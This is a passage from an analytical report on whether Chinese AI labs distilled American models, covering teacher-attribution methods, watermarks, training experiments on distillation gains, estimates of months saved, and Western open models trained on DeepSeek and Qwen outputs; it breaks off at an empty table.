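A better-known result about DeepSeek comes from a similar procedure. In early 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text, reported that 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's text matched OpenAI's style. Tech.co's *Study* describes three classifiers that Copyleaks used on text from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. According to Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT*, the company counted a match only when all three agreed, to reduce false positives. Copyleaks calls the result a "stylistic overlap" in the headline on its site, *Empowering Originality*, but 74.2% is the share of texts that the classifiers assigned to OpenAI, not the degree of similarity between the two styles.

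Since DeepSeek was not among those four families, OpenAI may have been the nearest match. Copyleaks' rule of unanimity makes its test stricter than Sun and colleagues', so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But Grok's 82.8% shows that an American rival can also have a large share. AI Aware, another detection vendor, reported similar results for DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and WizardLM-2, and suggested that several generations of distillation may be making most good models write alike. Copyleaks has a commercial interest in showing that its tools can settle such questions, and its result gives only modest support to the accusation against DeepSeek.

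### Methods that try to name the teacher

More recent research uses student models whose teachers are known, so researchers can count errors in identifying them. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases were unreliable for identifying a teacher, and that grammatical patterns worked better. "The quick answer" and "a simple method" share no words, but both consist of an article, an adjective and a noun, and models differ in how often they use such sequences.

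Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use probabilities instead. They take a candidate teacher's answers and calculate how probable the suspected student, *S*, considers each token. They do the same with an earlier version of the student, *R*, and subtract:

$$\text{score}(T) = \text{average} \log p_S(\text{answers of } T) - \text{average} \log p_R(\text{answers of } T)$$

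Some teachers write text that any model can predict easily. Subtracting the earlier version's result removes most of that advantage, so a high score means the student has moved towards this teacher in particular. The method almost always picked the right teacher from four candidates for 19 small students that the researchers trained themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from R1.

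Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher proved harder. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem using patterns of grammar, and needs only the models' text. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) presents a third method, which trains extra models with and without the teacher's reasoning to learn what each case looks like. The table gives the error rates.

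| Method | True teachers detected | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | 13 of 19 students | None of 19, or 5 of 19 when the threshold came from other teachers |
| Jang and colleagues, maths | 18 of 19 students | None of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, conversation | 15 of 19 students | None of 19 |
| Chen and Du | All, in a preliminary test of one teacher and one student family | Significance level of 2% |

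For the first two methods, a false accusation means that the test identified another model as the teacher after the researchers had removed the real teacher from the list. Zero false accusations in 19 cases is a good result, but it is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

Jang and colleagues also tested 12 models that other groups had built by training R1's students further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Their method traced all 12 back to R1. But they found that enough later fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, and that adding models closely related to the teacher to the list of candidates made it much harder to pick the right one. They warn that a negative result does not show that a developer never used a model's outputs.

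These tests are much easier than the cases in dispute. The student models the researchers trained had at most 4 billion parameters in the main tests, and each had learned from a single teacher in its last stage of training. A frontier lab may use many teachers at many stages, and may have one model rewrite another's answers. American companies also hide their models' reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's traces and compared only its final answers, their accuracy at identifying R1 fell from 100% to zero.

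They nevertheless tried their method on models whose teachers are unknown. R1 was the clear best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. R1 had come out two months earlier, early enough to have been the teacher.

For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. The researchers also found that o1 and o3 use characters outside the basic English set unusually often. Student models trained on o1's answers assign those answers a higher probability with the original characters than with codes in their place. The difference was 0.057 to 0.073 in four such models, and 0.937 in R1.

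This is more direct technical evidence of o1's influence on R1 than Copyleaks' result. But it has a serious weakness, because the reference model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is much smaller and older than R1, so the difference reflects every change DeepSeek made to its data between the two models. The same method ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for which no suitable reference model exists. Rawat and colleagues call these case studies preliminary. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

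### Ordinary ways to acquire a trace

Even a correct match does not show how the text got into the student's training data. DeepSeek says that V3 learned from web pages containing OpenAI's answers, and the pre-trained Llama's high identity score suggests that web text can have this effect.

Training on public datasets can also make models' styles more alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained models, one from Meta and one from Google, on UltraChat, a public collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Two labs that train on the same dataset can therefore end up with models that have similar styles without either lab querying OpenAI's models. According to Li and colleagues, the Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI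 had developed it.

A trace can also pass through several models. If QwQ-32B was trained on R1's outputs, and R1 had acquired traits of OpenAI's models, then QwQ-32B could show those traits even though Alibaba had only used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Such indirect help still matters for judging what Chinese labs could do without American models, but it is much weaker evidence that Alibaba broke OpenAI's rules.

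Bayes' rule shows how far a misidentification should change a reader's mind:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{trace if the lab distilled on purpose})}{P(\text{trace if it did not})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a lab did or did not deliberately distill a rival's model, and the lab's model then gives a rival's name in one of many test conversations. If the chance of this is 60% for a lab that distilled deliberately and 30% for one that did not, the odds of deliberate distillation double from 1:1 to 2:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 67%. The 60% and 30% are invented, but 30% is not far from the 35% of models in the LessWrong survey that gave a wrong name at least once.

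A more specific trace should count for more. The chance that a downloaded model repeatedly introduces itself as Claude in ordinary conversation might be 40% if it was distilled from Claude and 5% if it wasn't. Seeing this would move a reader from even odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A reader who is already 90% sure because of account records would move only to 95% on the weaker, less specific evidence. Multiplying the odds again for a match in style would be a mistake, because the same web pages could have caused both traces.

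### Watermarks and Bessent's claim

A provider can make a trace more specific by putting a watermark in its text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each position, and the software slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of unmarked text and more of marked text.

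A student trained on marked text can learn the same slight preference. Suppose 52% of its tokens fall in the favoured half. A sample of 10,000 tokens would then have 5,200 in that half instead of the expected 5,000, an excess of four standard deviations. If the tokens are independent, chance would produce an excess that large about three times in 100,000 tests. Web pages rarely produce such a pattern unless they contain the provider's marked text, so a watermark is much better evidence of the source than a name or a style.

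In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose tokens that should leave the most detectable mark on a student model trained on them. They use a stand-in model to predict what the student will learn, and report stronger detection with little loss of quality, even without knowing the student's design. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detection at false-positive rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, using 1,200 students of 24 designs for each watermark setting tested. Rawat and colleagues note, however, that further training can weaken or remove a watermark.

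On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones (The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*). He raised the possibility of sanctions in the same interview, MeriTalk reported. He named no companies and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

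If Bessent meant watermarks in the technical sense, some American provider must have marked its text, kept the key and found the pattern in a Chinese model at a stated error rate. That would be strong evidence, and the provider could publish the result without revealing the key. He may instead have meant that Chinese models call themselves Claude or write like ChatGPT, which was already public. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the day after the interview that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His answer makes it less likely that OpenAI had found its own watermark in them, though another company might have. Until someone publishes a test, Bessent's remark adds little to the accusations the government had already made.

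### Clear traces and small gains

Even a proven watermark would be weak evidence of how many months distillation had saved a lab, because a model picks up a teacher's habits long before it learns much from the teacher. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a small Qwen model after only 32 training examples.

They also trained two small models, each on about 1,000 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, and the Gemma model's rose from 38.1% to 53.4%. The method detected GPT-OSS as the teacher in both cases, so a detected trace is a poor guide to how much a student gained. Traces can help establish whether a lab used American outputs, but estimating the months saved requires measuring how much models improve by training on those outputs.

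## Training experiments: how much capability distillation adds

Several teams have trained smaller models with and without a teacher model's outputs and compared the results, though outsiders can't afford to do this with a frontier model. Some comparisons found no gain, while in others the student model's score on a maths test more than doubled. The results differ partly because the students learned from very different material.

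### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, an early test of distillation, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of text that included ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. People had already posted this text online, so the researchers didn't have to query OpenAI's API for it. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse.

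The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT itself answered the question a second time, it wrote a list again in 83% of cases.

Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the broad mixture lowered LLaMA's score to 15%, while training instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised it to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT.

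Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, so developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation data. They tried only simple imitation, and noted that using the teacher model to guide reinforcement learning might work better. Their data also predated reasoning models, so it contained few of the long worked solutions that later made distillation more effective.

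### Training on R1's reasoning

DeepSeek ran a larger experiment for *DeepSeek-R1*. It fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's main round of SFT, with no RL afterwards. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems with full traces. The average example lengths in the paper imply a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites but almost 30 times as many tokens as in the largest imitation dataset of 2023.

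| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
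| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter student solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but it did slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. This partly fits the 2023 finding. A student can learn a way of working through problems from a few billion tokens, but it has to get most of its factual knowledge elsewhere.

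DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher, using over 10,000 steps of RL on maths, coding and science problems. This version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one. The distilled model also led by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench.

That is strong evidence that a mid-sized model gains more from distillation from a good teacher than from RL. It is weaker evidence about the largest Chinese models, because RL works better on a larger base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME. RL alone on V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, produced R1-Zero, which scored 77.9%, higher than any of the distilled models.

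The teacher in this experiment was also Chinese. Anyone can download R1 and collect its full traces, and Western developers have trained open models on DeepSeek's and Qwen's outputs too. The experiment therefore measures how much a student gains from having a strong teacher at all. The counterfactual lag depends on the smaller gain a Chinese lab gets from using an American teacher instead of the best Chinese one.

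### Reconstructing o1's hidden reasoning

American providers usually hide their models' reasoning traces, which makes the models less useful as teachers than R1. In the autumn of 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to get around this in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They first trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model to write long, detailed solutions, then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of solutions from OpenAI's o1 series. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, the teacher was o1-mini. Users could see only a summary of o1-mini's reasoning, so the team prompted it to expand the summary into a full solution.

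The student, a Qwen model trained on o1-mini's solutions, solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12, and the paper's title says the student surpassed it. A one-problem difference could easily be luck, and the actual teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The comparison also leaves out the same Qwen model without this training, so it can't show how much of the score came from o1-mini's solutions.

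Huang and colleagues, a university team, took about ten weeks to get a model roughly level with o1-preview on one kind of problem. They date their project from 12 September, when OpenAI announced o1, to 22 November.

They also fine-tuned a general-purpose Qwen model on about 5,000 of the maths solutions and their Chinese translations. Expert ratings of its answers to planning questions rose from 81.6% to 88.0% on one set and from 77.2% to 87.2% on another. Its factual accuracy did not improve, and on one Chinese test it fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. The longer reasoning gave the model more chances to fabricate information, including the results of web searches it could not run.

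The students may have learned much less because the traces were hidden. R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from full traces, reached 91% of its teacher's AIME score, while the Shanghai student reached 62% of o1-mini's despite being more than twice as large as R1's student. But the Shanghai student also trained on far fewer examples, so the hidden traces may explain only part of the difference.

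### Learning from the student's own attempts

A student model that trains only on a teacher model's solutions learns to continue from the teacher's steps, which are mostly correct, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solutions. The teacher then computes the probability that it would have written each token itself. If the student calculates 17 × 20 and writes 350, the teacher gives that token a very low probability, and training makes the student less likely to repeat the error.

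At each position, training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities, *p*<sub>S</sub>, and the teacher's, *p*<sub>T</sub>. A common measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up a term for every token *v* in the vocabulary and equals zero when the two sets match:

$$D = \sum_v p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Alibaba used this method for its smaller Qwen3 models. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from larger Qwen3 models' answers, then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation.

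| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 55.0% | 55.6% | 42.0% | Not given |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The model that scored 74.4% also had the imitation training behind the 55.0% score, so the 19-point difference measures what on-policy distillation added. The blog post *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) instead treats the scores as the results of two competing methods. The fairer comparison is with RL, which on-policy distillation beat by 7 points with a tenth of the computing. The 1,800 hours exclude the computing used to make the teacher, which a company that distills a rival's model doesn't have to supply either.

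An API customer can't normally use this method, because it needs the teacher's probabilities. Two companies' models may also divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to match. Even with full access, the method can make a model worse. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), the standard version substantially reduced the maths, coding and science performance of Google's Gemma4-E4B-it, an already strong model.

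### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own work

RL also uses the student's own attempts, and for a mathematical reason it can't simply replace them with a teacher's. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the model answers each question several times, and each answer earns a reward *r*. The training software calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

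It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The values depend on this particular model's strengths and weaknesses, which can't be learned from another model's answers.

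A teacher's solutions can still make RL more productive by giving the student a better start. If a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the rate to 10%, the chance rises to 81%. The student then gets useful feedback from many more problems, which is how the early gains that CNAS describes could compound.

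DeepSeek reports using 147,000 processor hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, including 5,000 to create R1's SFT data. Buying that data from an American provider would have saved about 3% of the computing. If purchased traces had let DeepSeek skip R1-Zero altogether, the saving could have approached 70%, but the company would have learned much less about how to do RL.

### An API model as a grader

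An API model can't supply the student's attempts, but it can judge them. Researchers have recently found ways to do this with text alone.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. A second model learned to tell their answers apart, and the student earned a higher reward when its answers looked more like GPT-5-Chat's. This method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's chat quality score from 50.0 to 52.1, while ordinary imitation raised it to 50.6. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Because the student started within two points of GPT-5-Chat, this test provides little evidence of how much difficult reasoning the student learned.

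Grading against a checklist improved maths performance much more. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each problem, the teacher wrote four solutions and the student wrote eight. The teacher compared the two sets and listed four to 12 criteria, weighted by importance. It then checked each student solution against the list, without access to its own solutions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the solution met.

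One problem was to find a number *n* that makes *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 divisible by 2,024. No such number exists, because the expression is always odd. One attempt, which factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument, met criteria worth 17 of the 22 points and received a reward of 0.77. Another, which guessed 337 after a made-up derivation, received 0.23.

Training raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2% to 65.0%. Chi and colleagues' method reached only 27.5% on the same test, which suggests that sounding like the teacher helps little in competition maths. A simpler method, in which a model judged the attempts without a checklist, reached 62.5%, so the checklist added little.

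Hong and colleagues also compared distillation from text with distillation from probabilities, using an open-weight Qwen3 teacher that could provide both. On AIME 2024, the checklist method, which needs only text, scored 63.3%, compared with 47.9% for standard on-policy distillation, which uses probabilities, and 26.7% for plain imitation. In this case, an API customer without access to probabilities could still have used the highest-scoring method.

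The gains may look larger than they are. The student ran with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off, so training may have brought out an ability it already had. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* reports that improving a model's reasoning is much harder when that reasoning is already strong. The main comparisons also don't include RL with automatic answer checking, which needs no teacher for problems like these. On GPQA Diamond, the student's score rose by less than one point.

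An API model can also explain a student model's mistakes. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's answers and returns written diagnoses and corrections. The student later tries again without help, and an automatic check decides the reward.

Using an API to grade each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts once would take fewer than half of the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek over two weeks of July 2026. But training has to wait for the grades, and a network of proxy accounts could return them slowly and unreliably. In Interconnects, Lambert called it "extremely unlikely" that DeepSeek had used Claude this way in the earlier campaign, because its access was so widely distributed.

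Most of these experiments test maths, science or chat, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese labs mainly wanted coding and agentic work from Claude. A grader could be worth more for long agentic tasks that have no answer key, and less for programs that a computer can test.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

Epoch AI based its April 2026 guess, that distillation saves several-fold but probably less than tenfold in computing power, on three comparisons:

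- R1's Qwen students matched the GPQA Diamond scores of models that had used several times more computing in pre-training. On the MATH test, the saving was much larger, at several orders of magnitude.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how its makers trained it, so sixfold is an upper limit for this case.
- OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Voters nevertheless preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

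The three comparisons use different measures (compute, tokens and parameters), and Epoch says it isn't clear how to convert one into another. Epoch also cautions that small student models lose some of the teacher's abilities, and that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than on other work. It adds that American labs could keep their best models private, and that a lab still needs its own RL to develop reasoning across a range of tasks.

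Epoch mistakenly states in a note that DeepSeek's student models learned from R1's full output probabilities, which an API customer couldn't get. The R1 paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by R1. The result is therefore more relevant to API distillation than Epoch thought, although the text included the full reasoning traces that American companies hide.

A more serious problem is that the students in the R1 and OpenAI comparisons are much smaller than their teachers. Moonshot and DeepSeek want to improve very large models that are already close to the American ones and so have less to learn from them. In Alibaba's DistilQwen2.5 experiment, for example, the larger students gained much less than the smaller ones. A several-fold saving may therefore be too high an estimate for a Chinese lab's best model.

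### Converting the saving into months

Epoch AI doesn't convert its estimate into time. One rough method is to ask how long the frontier takes to increase its effective compute by the same factor. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a lab that doubles its chips and its efficiency has four times as much. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year and distillation saves a factor of *k*, the saving is worth *m* months:

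$$g^{m/12} = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The table is an illustration. Its growth rates are assumptions, and only the range of savings comes from Epoch's guess.

| Saving in computing power (*k*) | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 times | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
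| 5 times | 12.0 months | 8.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 times | 17.2 months | 12.0 months | 9.2 months |

The last row also allows a rough check. Epoch puts the Chinese labs' disadvantage in computing power at about tenfold, which would mean a 12-month lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year and nothing else affects the lag. Epoch's measured average is seven months, so something else has shortened the lag by five months, equivalent to a 2.6-fold saving in compute. If effective compute instead grows fivefold or 20-fold a year, the equivalent saving is 3.9-fold or 1.7-fold, respectively.

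Distillation would explain only part of that saving, because benchmark inflation, copied research ideas and the Chinese labs' own efficiency would also contribute. A threefold saving from distillation alone is therefore hard to reconcile with tenfold growth, unless distillation also offsets some other disadvantage of Chinese labs, such as weaker algorithms.

The conversion could overstate the time saved because it compares distillation with having no teacher. A Chinese lab without American outputs could train on outputs from the best Chinese model, which is only some months behind the American ones. It could also hire experts to write training data, as the Zyphra developer suggests.

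This estimate could understate the time saved because it uses the growth rate of effective compute at the frontier. A lab that lost access to American outputs would have to make up the difference with its own computing power, which may grow more slowly under export controls. If its effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a threefold saving would equal 8.2 months instead of 5.7. Some work also takes time however many chips a lab has. Engineers must build RL environments and find out which data helps, and access to a working American agent may shorten that work.

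For a leading Chinese lab in 2026, the 5.7-month estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The threefold saving behind it comes mainly from small student models with much larger teachers, and the lab could learn from good Chinese models instead of US ones. Two to four months seems a more reasonable guess, but no experiment has tested it on a frontier model. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that distillation's effect on the lag will be easy to measure as a length of time.

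## Western open models trained on DeepSeek and Qwen outputs

Moonshot and Alibaba do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how much of it came from American models. Several Western groups publish theirs or describe it in detail, and a good deal of it came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. These Western groups are a useful comparison because we know which teacher models they used, how their own models scored afterwards, and usually how much text they took from the teachers.

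### Reasoning data from R1 and QwQ

In January 2025, R1 gave Western researchers a strong reasoning model with fully visible traces, which OpenAI withheld. Hugging Face started Open-R1 that month to reproduce R1 in public, and other projects used its collection of maths solutions. A smaller project, s1, used about 1,000 carefully chosen problems. Its first version was trained on traces from Google's Gemini, and a later version, s1.1, on traces from R1. Google soon hid Gemini's traces, and Lambert says in Interconnects that the reason was probably fear of distillation.

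Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to find out what makes good reasoning data. In each one, they changed one step in making the data, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked well, but removing answers that looked wrong did not significantly improve results.

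Guha and colleagues' final dataset had 1.2 million examples. The Qwen model they trained on it solved 53.3% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 38.0% for the model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Guha's team also reports a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, but they scored DeepSeek's distilled model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead is less than five points.

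Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better maths teacher than R1, a stronger model. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But a student trained on QwQ's maths solutions averaged 71.6% on maths tests, compared with 64.8% for one trained on R1's. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude and switched to a somewhat weaker Chinese teacher might therefore lose less than the two teachers' scores suggest. The experiment used a small student, far below both teachers, so the result may not hold for a lab's best model. QwQ and the student are also both Qwen models, which may have made QwQ's text easier to learn from.

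### Where imitation stopped helping

*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, fine-tuned it on a dataset that included about 3.9 million reasoning examples, mostly from R1, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | After fine-tuning | After RL | R1, the teacher |
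|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 66.4% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 74.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 70.0% |

Imitation brought NVIDIA's model close to R1's performance, and RL then raised it above R1. The RL used about 140,000 processor hours, nearly as many as the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1 together. NVIDIA's model needed more compute per token, so the two figures don't measure equal amounts of learning, but NVIDIA clearly still needed a large RL run after training on R1's traces. More imitation could even make the final result worse. Bercovich and colleagues had fine-tuned versions with higher scores, but started RL from an earlier one because it led to a better final model.

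The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reached a similar limit. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their own 32-billion-parameter base model and fine-tuned it on about 2.25 million examples, with traces mostly from QwQ-32B and R1. The resulting model solved 73.5% of the AIME 2024 problems. Further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made it worse, which the researchers took as a sign of "saturation on learning from imitation".

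Ai2 also reused the same traces by pairing each Qwen3 32B answer with one from a tiny Qwen3 model and training Olmo 3 to prefer the better answer, which raised its score to 76.0%. A long RL run then raised the score to 80.6%, nearly matching Qwen3 32B's 80.8%. Olmo 3 still trailed Qwen3 32B by about ten points on GPQA.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed examples that named other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. As a result, Olmo 3 shows few obvious signs that its training data includes well over a million traces written by Chinese models. This is another reason not to read much into a model's account of its own origins.

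### The successors in 2026

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, which the company pre-trained itself on 20 trillion tokens. By then NVIDIA wanted examples of agentic work more than maths solutions, and it chose a different teacher for each job:

- DeepSeek-V3.2 produced most of the roughly 370,000 conversations in which a model completes tasks by typing commands.
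- MiniMax and GLM models carried out long web searches, some of which needed 50 to 100 queries.
- A MiniMax model and Qwen3-Coder fixed real software faults.

Qwen3 models also generated some of the pre-training text, including 5.4 million summaries of legal cases. NVIDIA tested one such dataset, made up of factual questions that Qwen3 generated from encyclopedia articles. Adding it to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pre-training raised that model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%.

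The other main successor is Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) highlighted Inkling's use of data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says it pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on text from several open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing. Most of the post-training computing went into RL, with over 30 million attempts, almost six times as many as R1-Zero made.

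Thinking Machines has not said how many examples it took from Kimi. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's training data documentation, so Inkling is a less informative case than Olmo 3.

### Outputs and downloaded weights

A developer can also build directly on a Chinese model's weights (its parameters). This transfers far more than training on outputs does, because the weights contain everything the model learned in pre-training. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a count in which Qwen's share of new fine-tuned open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That count includes models of any size and quality, so it measures popularity better than capability.

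| Project | Weights it started from | Chinese models whose outputs it used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts (final version) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | QwQ-32B |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Meta's Llama 3.1 | R1, Qwen2.5 |
| Olmo 3 | Its own | QwQ-32B, R1, Qwen3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Its own | DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax, GLM, Qwen3 |
| Inkling | Its own | Kimi K2.5 and others not named |

OpenThoughts combines both kinds of borrowing, so its scores, unlike those of the other four, can't show how outputs would affect a purely Western model. There are also mixed cases, such as *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller NVIDIA model. The reward model that graded its answers is called Qwen3-Nemotron-235B, which suggests that NVIDIA built it from Qwen3's weights. If so, Nemotron 3 Super could have learned from the grades of a Chinese-derived model without containing any of the Chinese model's parameters.

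### Borrowing in both directions

A comparison between countries usually treats the American models as independent. When the American model is open-weight, that may be wrong, and the correction for distillation then needs a second term:

$$\text{lag without borrowing} = \text{measured lag} + \text{months saved by the Chinese lab} - \text{months saved by the American lab}$$

Suppose an American open model reaches some score in June and a Chinese one reaches it in August. Suppose also that training on Chinese outputs saved the American lab three months, and training on American outputs saved the Chinese lab two. Without those outputs, the American lab would have reached the score in September and the Chinese lab in October, so the lag would have been one month instead of two.

 

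The second term is close to zero for the lag estimates that matter most, because closed American models set the frontier in them. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%, so Anthropic would gain little by imitating GLM. The OpenThoughts result doesn't change this, because QwQ, though weaker than R1, was still much stronger than its student.

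Ideas do reach the closed American labs, which can read the same DeepSeek papers that open-model developers use. Epoch AI notes that labs with plenty of computing power can copy labs with less, especially when the labs with less publish their models. Inkling's architecture largely follows DeepSeek-V3's, and NVIDIA and Ai2 both used versions of an RL method that DeepSeek had published.

### Whether the borrowers caught up

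If training on outputs were enough to match the best Chinese open models, well-funded Western groups with the same data should have done so. NVIDIA did for a while. In April 2025, three months after R1's release, Artificial Analysis ranked its largest Llama-Nemotron model as the most capable open model. But besides training on outputs, NVIDIA had started from one of the largest open Western models and added its own reinforcement learning.

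The 2026 models did less well. Thinking Machines published these scores:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
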